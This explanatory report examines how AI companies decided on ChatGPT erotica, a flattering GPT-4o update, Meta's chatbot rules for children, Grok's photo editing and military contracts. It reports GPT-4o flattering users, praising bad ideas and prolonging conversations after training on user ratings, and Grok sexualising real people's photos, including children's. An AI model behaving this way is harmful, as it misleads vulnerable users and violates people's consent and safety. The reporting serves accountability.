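In August 2025 Sam Altman told an interviewer that he was proud of OpenAI for resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar", which would increase growth but conflict with its long-term goals. Two months later he announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. In the post, quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*, he wrote that OpenAI could safely relax its restrictions because it had dealt with "the serious mental health issues" and had new tools.

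The investor Mark Cuban replied that he didn't see how OpenAI could keep teenagers out, and that nobody yet knew how addictive such chatbots could be. Altman wrote in response to his critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He also said he had meant erotica only as one example of giving adults more freedom.

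Altman announced the plan in a public post, but it isn't known who first suggested it inside the company. He gave employees no warning of the post, and some were frustrated by it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal also reported that he had suggested erotic content would increase growth and revenue. In the same month as the post, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told all staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The reporting doesn't directly tie the erotica plan to that goal.

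### What the outside advisers could do

Hours before Altman's post, OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers and clinicians to advise it on users' mental health. The council had held its first session the week before. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the members' job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". OpenAI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' well-being, but by then Altman had promised the feature and named a month for it.

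OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. All eight members objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would gain access to the feature. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead despite such concerns. OpenAI therefore seems to have informed its advisers more than consulted them on whether to allow erotica, although they could still have influenced how it built the feature.

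Figures on OpenAI's age checks supported the worry about minors. The company planned to estimate users' ages with AI instead of requiring everyone to prove their identity, and at one point its system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Around 100 million people under 18 were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could have given up to 12 million of them access to the feature. OpenAI replied that its system performed as well as others in the industry and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Both points may be true, but they don't address the council's objection to launching the feature with a system that could fail.

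Some OpenAI employees raised further risks, including compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme content, and chatbots replacing real relationships.

### Ryan Beiermeister's objections and dismissal

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote the rules on how people could use ChatGPT. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, which also draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that she told colleagues she opposed OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. She thought the company's protections against child exploitation material were too weak, and that it couldn't keep adult content away from teenagers well enough.

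It isn't clear whether she raised these objections with Altman, or whether anyone asked for her team's view before his October post. The team may have known about the plan and been surprised only by when it was announced. If Altman didn't consult the people who write the rules before announcing the change, he skipped a step that most readers would expect to be routine.

OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false" in a statement quoted by The Currency. OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and denied any link between her dismissal and the concerns she had raised.

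Landymore treats the dismissal as suspicious but offers no direct evidence that the company's stated reason was false. The timing is weak evidence, because although OpenAI removed a prominent opponent of the plan while preparing the launch, it could also have received a complaint and acted on it during those months. To choose between the accounts, an outsider would need to see the complaint, the company's investigation and the dates when managers learned of her objections, none of which are public.

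### Why OpenAI put the feature on hold

OpenAI had begun postponing the feature before the January briefing. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reported that in December Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 because the company wanted to get better at predicting ages. In early March a spokesperson said OpenAI was delaying the launch again to work on higher priorities, such as making the model more intelligent and more personal. Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) reported that the company still wanted to release the feature eventually.

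Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. A spokesperson confirmed to the newspaper that the plan was "on hold", according to Business Today (2026). In September the Brazilian newspaper Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

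By March, OpenAI's plan for an erotic ChatGPT had run into several problems. Its engineers found it hard to safely reverse the training that made its models avoid sexual content. When they used data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the work fitted the company's mission. Investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive.

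That is plausible, since the advisers' unanimous opposition in January had no visible effect for about two months. But the two objections are hard to separate. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths, and in March it told investors that these were among the main risks to its business. An adviser who warns about suicides and an investor who worries about lawsuits may be describing the same danger, though the investor is better able to make the company listen. Nobody has reported who made the final decision to shelve the feature.

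It isn't clear that the council was responsible for the limits on the planned feature either. OpenAI intended to allow erotic text but not images, voice or video. However, according to TechSpot, Altman had earlier said that the company had no intention of creating AI-generated pornography, so it may have chosen to allow only text before the council met.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

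Altman's post referred to "mental health issues" that OpenAI had been hearing about since March 2025, when he and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked a few senior colleagues to look into it. In April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the problem worse. The new version praised bad ideas, encouraged impulsive actions and fed users' anger and doubts, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy.

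OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and nobody proposed changing the rule. The behaviour came from training. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rewards a model's answers according to several signals, which might include whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal rewarded flattery. Together with other changes, it weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

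Engineers produced many candidate versions and kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing the results. The winner was a version staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

HH also had to go through what the company calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought something was wrong with HH. It did too much to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

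OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off and some were more concerned about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. Both accounts could be accurate if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but didn't put that word in its test feedback. The difference matters because a manager can dismiss vague unease more easily than a named problem that the company's own rules discourage.

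The testers also had no measurement to weigh against the A/B results. OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse, whereas HH was harmful to people using it normally.

OpenAI acknowledges that it chose to rely on the favourable numbers despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Turley oversaw the update, but neither OpenAI nor the Times identifies who made the final decision, so it would be unfair to assume that he made it alone.

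OpenAI finished releasing the update, HH, on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately. One joked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and got an encouraging reply. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began returning to an earlier version on Monday.

That earlier version, called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman admitted had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than the version before. The users' revolt got rid of HH but left hundreds of millions of people with GG as the default until August, when OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. It's hard to say how many the flattery caused, since some of those people might have become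 ill anyway.

### New approval rules at OpenAI

Within about a week of the release, OpenAI announced several changes to how it approves updates:

- It would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block one.
- It would block a launch on the strength of testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even if the A/B results looked good.
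- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before the general release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The second promise addresses the mistake directly, because under that rule the testers' unease could have been enough to stop HH. But OpenAI didn't say who would give the approval, or that testers could block a launch themselves. Testers still have to persuade someone who will also see how many users came back.

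Outsiders cannot easily tell how well the new rules have worked. In an October 2025 message, Turley complained that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, so the pressure that favoured HH hadn't gone away. However, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, the kind of decision the company had promised to make.

### Meta's rules for conversations with children

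OpenAI's testers had doubts and were overruled, but the known record at Meta contains only approvals and no internal objections. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. It covered Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, according to the Reuters text published by Global News.

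Under these standards, a chatbot could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but it couldn't describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay or describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, the rules permitted a line in which a chatbot took a young user's hand and guided them to the bed. The standards also allowed chatbots to demean people on the basis of legally protected characteristics, as long as they didn't dehumanise them.

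Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that let chatbots flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. It said the passages were an error and inconsistent with its wider policies. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

Someone had thought about where to draw the line, because the rules distinguished flirting from descriptions of sexual acts and singled out children under 13. "An error" could still mean that reviewers hadn't noticed the passages, which is possible in such a long document. Reviewers often read only the parts that concern their own department, so a signature on the whole doesn't prove that anyone considered each example. Senator Ed Markey called it "inexplicable" that the passages had ever been there. In a letter, he pointed out that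 the document repeatedly used invented examples involving children, although Meta says it bars children from its platforms.

Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to make the chatbots as engaging as possible after more cautious versions seemed boring. That pressure could have led reviewers to accept examples they would otherwise have rejected. Meta declined to comment on Zuckerberg's role in the rules, and there is no evidence that he approved or even saw the passages about children. It is also unknown who drafted those passages and whether anyone in the departments that signed off had objected to them.

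Meta had received outside warnings. ParentsTogether Action, a children's rights group, issued an advisory about the dangers of the company's chatbot four months before the Reuters report, according to Common Dreams. Markey had also urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots. Meta removed the passages only after Reuters, which had a copy of the standards, asked about them.

Of the four cases, this one casts the most doubt on requiring several departments to agree, a safeguard reformers often suggest. Meta apparently had this requirement, yet the reviewers, who included lawyers and an ethicist, approved the passages about children. The process might have worked better if someone responsible specifically for children's safety had been required to sign those pages separately.

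### Grok and the editing of real people's photographs

Around the start of January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could post a photograph of a real person and get Grok to show that person in a bikini or lingerie, or nearly naked. Some of these people were children. Nolan (2026) reported that researchers found the tool had been producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour.

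There is no public account of who decided that Grok should accept such requests, or whether anyone at xAI reviewed the feature with this use in mind. The company may have deliberately set few limits, or it may have failed to anticipate what people would do. xAI's safety framework doesn't specify who approves a release.

The reporting on internal objections is thin. People familiar with xAI told journalists that resistance inside the company had hampered stricter controls. One insider said that Elon Musk, who runs xAI and owns X, was "really unhappy" about restrictions on explicit content, even as staff raised concerns. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* reports that several senior people left xAI's small trust and safety team around the same time. These accounts make it plausible that Musk's views discouraged stricter rules. But the remark about his unhappiness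 comes from one unnamed person, and it doesn't establish that he rejected a particular safeguard or that the safety staff left because of this dispute.

The company first responded on 4 January, when X's safety account warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers, who could still make the images. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* recounts that several governments had by then demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok.

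On 14 January the company announced a broader rule. It said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. It would also block the generation of such images where they were illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*.

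It is not even clear which company wrote this rule. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) attributes it to xAI, while The Washington Times (2026) attributes it to the safety team at X. Musk controls both companies, so he could presumably have ordered or vetoed it, but neither announcement named the person who made the decision. The safety staff may have proposed the same rule weeks earlier. If they did, government threats probably did more than their arguments to get it adopted.

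The new rule also didn't work reliably. The Washington Times noted reports that people could still use Grok to undress subjects in images after the announcement. In early February Reuters published a test in which nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves or colleagues, fully clothed. Grok still produced sexualised and humiliating images in private chats, even when the reporters warned that the person hadn't consented, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). X had restricted Grok's public image features, so users could get round the change by moving to a private chat.

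### How far the four cases can be generalised

| | OpenAI's erotica plan | GPT-4o update | Meta's standards | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by | Altman announced it; originator unknown | Staff working on ChatGPT | Unknown | Unknown |
| Consulted | Outside council, after the announcement | Model Behavior team and A/B test users | Legal, public policy and engineering staff, whose approval Meta obtained | Unknown |
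| Decided by | Apparently Altman; unknown who shelved it | Unknown; Turley oversaw the update | The departments that signed; any higher approval unknown | Unknown |
| Objections | Beiermeister, other staff, all eight advisers, investors | Testers thought the model felt off | None known inside; warnings from a children's group and a senator | Unspecified concerns from staff |
| What changed | Feature on hold, for several possible reasons | Nothing before release; withdrawal after users complained | Passages removed after Reuters asked | New limits after public and government pressure |

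A single well-documented case can show that something is possible. OpenAI admits that it released the GPT-4o update despite its own testers' doubts, and Meta's standards show that a harmful rule could pass review by lawyers and an ethicist. The evidence about who objected to the erotica plan is weaker, because most of it comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal or the Financial Times. The many other outlets that carried the story mostly repeated those two newspapers, so they add little evidence.

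These cases do not show how often staff lose such arguments. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and the public knows in detail what testers thought of only one. If testers had stopped a bad version of another update, users would never have seen it and reporters would have had no scandal to investigate. There is even less evidence when a product manager drops an idea after a private conversation with the policy team.

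This also affects what we can conclude from the most striking pattern in the table. In all four cases the company changed course only after pressure from people with more leverage than its safety staff, such as users, investors, governments or the press. But journalists would find mostly cases like these even at a company where the experts usually won, since the public hears about a bad decision mainly when the experts have failed to prevent it. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that companies ignore their own experts until outsiders force them to listen.

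Companies could supply the missing figures without revealing private conversations. OpenAI, for instance, has promised to block launches because of a model's behaviour. It could publish how many launches it has blocked for this reason since May 2025, and how many it approved despite a tester's objection.

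## Case reports on military use

Decisions about military customers are better documented than the chatbot disputes, partly because one of them ended up in court. Google withdrew a public pledge, Anthropic refused a customer's terms, and OpenAI signed a contract and amended it three days after announcing it.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge because its staff protested. The company was supplying AI to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and in 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology. Google did not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons and certain kinds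 of surveillance, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

The employees got most of what they wanted, but only after Google had taken the contract. The principles also gave them no say in later changes.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the pledge not to use AI for weapons from its AI principles. The pledge had been in a section called "AI applications we will not pursue", which was still on the company's website a week earlier, according to Zeff's *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (2025). Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the new principles in a blog post, citing a "global competition" for leadership in AI (Fortune, 2025). They also argued that democracies should lead AI development, and a spokesperson sent that passage to reporters who asked about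 the missing pledge, according to Love, Solon and Alba's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025).

Hassabis and Manyika publicly endorsed the change, but it isn't known who made the decision or whether the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, discussed it. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that the company had dropped the commitment without input from its employees. Koul might not have heard about a private conversation with a few researchers, but would presumably have noticed if Google had consulted its workforce in general.

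After Google removed the pledge, employees could no longer quote it against a future project like Project Maven, though the removal did not commit the company to building a weapon.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the US military before their dispute. It supplied Claude Gov, a version of Claude, to national security agencies through partner companies. In January 2026, the terms for the Department of War allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

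In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, handled much of the negotiation himself. Between December and early March he exchanged emails and draft contract wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic told the court in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that it had never tested Claude for either use.

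On 24 February Amodei and Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Hegseth gave them until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

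The court's account of the negotiations mentions no vote by Anthropic's board and no consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors very probably knew what was happening, since Amodei and his sister Daniela both sit on the board. The board had also recently approved version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. But the two bans were in the usage terms, which the RSP's approval rule doesn't cover. Anthropic later presented evidence that the dispute could cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Most companies would want their directors to discuss a decision with that much money at stake before it was made.

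Other senior managers took part. According to The Decoder, Michael demanded to speak to Amodei just before the deadline and was told that Amodei was meeting with his leadership team and needed more time. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m.

### The government's response and two court rulings

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Department of War six months to phase it out. Hegseth's post also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower and covered work on national security systems. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

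Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August, the California court ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government's views, had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law aimed at adversaries who sabotage military systems. The judge accepted that the department was free to choose its AI supplier.

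On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a broader 2018 law on procurement security, which covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had objected that it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The judges answered that Anthropic shaped each new version through training and that the department would need new versions. They also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

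Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs near it in the law, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covered deceptive, hostile acts but not a contractor openly enforcing limits on its product. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

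Since the appeals ruling, any AI company that refuses to drop a restriction could lose its government contract and also be shut out of the systems that other contractors build for the department. This strengthens the case for involving the board, because directors who have agreed to a restriction in advance will find it harder to abandon a chief executive who defends it.

### How OpenAI's ban on military use ended

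OpenAI's usage policies forbade "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted those words. In its changelog, OpenAI described the revision as making the policies clearer. The Intercept reported the deletion two days later. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. A spokesperson said some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted the company's mission. OpenAI did not say who had approved the change or whether it had consulted its staff.

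Two years later, OpenAI moved from unclassified work to classified systems within about a week. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had at first planned to do only unclassified work with the Pentagon, and that the talks sped up that week, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. Michael had contacted Altman at least two days before the break with Anthropic, while looking for alternatives. "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump," Michael told the New Yorker, as quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. Mowshowitz's *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* quotes a New York Times report that the Pentagon and OpenAI had agreed on a framework before Anthropic's deadline passed.

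OpenAI's staff learned of this in stages. On the evening of 26 February, Altman told them in a memo that he shared Anthropic's "red lines" against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons but still wanted a deal, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). He also argued that a private company could not outrank an elected government, according to Newser's *OpenAI Chief Jumps Into Pentagon-Anthropic AI Fray*.

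*OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) describes an all-staff meeting that Altman held on Friday afternoon. He told staff that an agreement was emerging under which OpenAI would run its own safeguards and the government would not force a model to do something it refused to do. He also said the Pentagon was willing to put the company's red lines in the contract. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for the leadership. A few hours later, Altman announced that the two sides had reached an agreement.

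OpenAI employees had about a day's notice of the talks and a few hours' notice of the likely terms. Some may have objected in that time, but no report describes the company asking for their views or showing them the contract. OpenAI mentions no review by the board or the Safety and Security Committee in its account of the agreement. It is unclear whether the committee's right to approve safety and security actions covers customer contracts.

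### What staff heard and what the contract allowed

The wording OpenAI published on 28 February was weaker than its red lines. One red line was that nobody would use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract let the department use the models "for all lawful purposes". One clause barred the models from independently directing such weapons, but only where law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. The contract also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for dispute about what counted as constrained.

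OpenAI answered that the wording was only one layer of protection. Its models would run on cloud servers, not on devices such as drones, its own filters would stay in place, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work with the department. It also said that the contract referred to the laws and policies as they stood, so later changes wouldn't loosen the terms. These are real protections, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its own limits once Claude Gov was running on the department's systems. But a model on a cloud server can still help select a target, and OpenAI's outside critics had seen only the clauses it chose to publish.

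Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly called the extra restrictions "window dressing", according to Fortune (2026). Another researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it. Many employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that staff and independent analysts also called for outside lawyers to read the full contract and share their analysis with worried employees.

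On Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including deliberate tracking with data bought from companies, such as phone location records. The department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the amendment significantly improved the terms on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

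In a post to employees that day, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI presented the amendment as a clarification of principles the two sides already shared. Staff objections probably contributed to the amendment, but customers were also protesting and Claude had just reached the top of Apple's App Store chart, so it's hard to say how much the employees would have achieved alone.

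The next day, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, Altman told another staff meeting that OpenAI did not "get to make operational decisions" about how the Pentagon used its technology. He said employees might approve of one military strike and not another, but they had no say in such decisions. Amodei had taken much the same view of military decisions in February. The critics inside OpenAI had mostly objected to the terms on which the company agreed to supply its models, rather than to its lack of control over operations.

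Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics hardware at OpenAI, resigned within days. She accepted that AI had a role in national security but objected, in posts quoted by Michigan Public (2026), that the company had announced the agreement before properly defining its limits on surveillance and lethal autonomy. She called this a "governance concern first and foremost", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense*. OpenAI replied that the agreement made its red lines clear and offered a workable path for responsible national security work.

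### Did staff or the board take part beforehand?

| | Google, 2025 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public face of the decision | Hassabis and Manyika | Amodei | Altman |
| Staff before the decision | Not asked, according to a union leader | Leadership team and head of policy took part; role of other staff unknown | Told of the talks a day ahead and of likely terms hours ahead |
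| Board before the decision | Unknown | No recorded vote | No recorded review |
| Staff afterwards | Criticism from the union | No prominent objection known | Open letter, public criticism and a resignation |
| Change after objections | None known | None | Stricter wording on surveillance |

In each case, almost all the evidence of wider staff involvement dates from after the decision. Board involvement is harder to judge, because directors could have discussed all three decisions without anyone publishing the minutes.

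The lack of known protest at Anthropic doesn't show that it consulted its staff better. Amodei was defending limits the company already had, and many employees had presumably joined knowing about them. If he had accepted the Pentagon's terms after the same private discussions, Anthropic might have faced the kind of reaction OpenAI did.

In March, a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the appeals court supporting Anthropic, a rival of both companies. Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have given these employees as formal a role in its own decisions about military use.

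### Acting quickly or reviewing first

Altman defended the speed of the agreement by saying he wanted to calm a dangerous dispute between the government and the AI industry. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle with Anthropic. If a quick agreement would persuade the government to withdraw its threats, waiting a week for internal review could have done real harm. The agreement didn't stop Anthropic from receiving its formal designation days later, but Altman couldn't have known that on the Friday.

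Negotiators also need to be able to keep discussions confidential and make commitments. Consulting a large workforce makes confidentiality difficult. The Wall Street Journal saw Altman's Thursday memo almost immediately, and Fortune had a summary of Friday's staff meeting the same day. Leaks can have consequences. When Michael justified Anthropic's designation, one of his complaints was that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press during private negotiations.

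Another argument is that OpenAI's researchers are unelected, while voters choose the government that commands the military. This is a stronger argument against letting a company direct military operations than against letting it decide what to sell. Both sides in the California case accepted that the department could buy from someone else.

The best evidence for reviewing an agreement before signing it is how soon OpenAI had to revise this one. The Pentagon accepted stricter wording on bought data within three days, and Anthropic had reportedly sought similar guarantees in its own failed talks. A lawyer or policy specialist who read the draft on Thursday might well have asked for the same clause. OpenAI's board included a suitable reviewer, Paul Nakasone, who had run the NSA until 2024. However, the Pentagon may have agreed only to protect a deal it had already announced, and might have refused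 the same request before signing.

The need for speed was a weaker excuse at Anthropic, where the talks had been going on since the autumn. During those months, the board could have discussed which restrictions the company would keep, and what it would give up to keep them, without slowing the talks.

A board could settle those limits before negotiations start and let the chief executive agree to anything within them. Anthropic's two bans could have worked this way. At OpenAI, the directors could have authorised only unclassified work, so Altman would have had to come back to them before moving to classified systems. Half a dozen directors can meet by phone in an afternoon and are less likely to leak than several thousand employees. This would help the staff less, but the company could ask them about the general limits well before it had a particular customer in mind. OpenAI held listening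 sessions while drafting its principles for government work, so this is feasible.

### How a contract changes a company's position

Google's decision was visible because it edited a public page. Anthropic had relaxed its position for the military without needing to edit one, because a large customer can get different treatment at several points:

1. The contract can replace the public usage policy with its own terms, as Anthropic's did for intelligence work and offensive cyber operations.
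2. The company can supply a different model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work.
3. The company can change the monitoring. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can intervene when they detect harmful use. On Claude Gov they only record risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

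Someone who compared the old and new versions of Anthropic's public policy would miss most of this. Much of what is known about the Pentagon's terms became public only because the company sued.

If a customer breaks a contract restriction, the company's main remedy may be to end the contract, but it has to find out about the breach first. OpenAI kept more ability to detect breaches than Anthropic had, because OpenAI runs its own filters on the cloud servers.

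Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to check major contracts against its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Neither OpenAI nor Google is known to have a similar rule. But surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly fall outside the RSP's thresholds, so if Amodei had given up Anthropic's bans on both in February, the officer would probably have had no grounds to object.

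## What staff and former staff say about being heard

Employees who complain that an AI company ignored them can mean quite different things:

- The company told them about a change only after making it.
- It told them beforehand but never asked what they thought.
- It asked, heard their objections and went ahead anyway.
- It punished them for objecting.

OpenAI's recent history includes examples, or at least allegations, of all four. Sam Altman surprised his staff with the post about erotica. He told them about the Pentagon talks a day ahead, but no report describes him asking for their views. Testers gave their opinion of the flattering GPT-4o update, and the company overruled them. Ryan Beiermeister lost her job after opposing the erotica plan, though OpenAI denies any connection.

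Being overruled is the least scandalous of these, because anyone who advises without a veto will sometimes lose. Punishment does the most damage, since it can also silence colleagues who keep their jobs. It is the hardest to prove, because a company can nearly always offer another reason for what it did.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models'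 reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

OpenAI said Korbak and two colleagues had mishandled sensitive information. A week later, the three published their letter to the company's oversight bodies. In the letter, they responded to the reasons they had been given and to rumours within the company.

| Subject | The researchers' answer | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A leak to The Information about less monitorable models | They weren't the source, and the article undermined their own work | Who leaked it |
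| Korbak's contact with METR | It was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation | What he shared and which rule it broke |
| Balesni's contact with other companies | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details | Whether anyone approved the material he shared |
| Wang's access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave it to her for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether the investigation found anything more |
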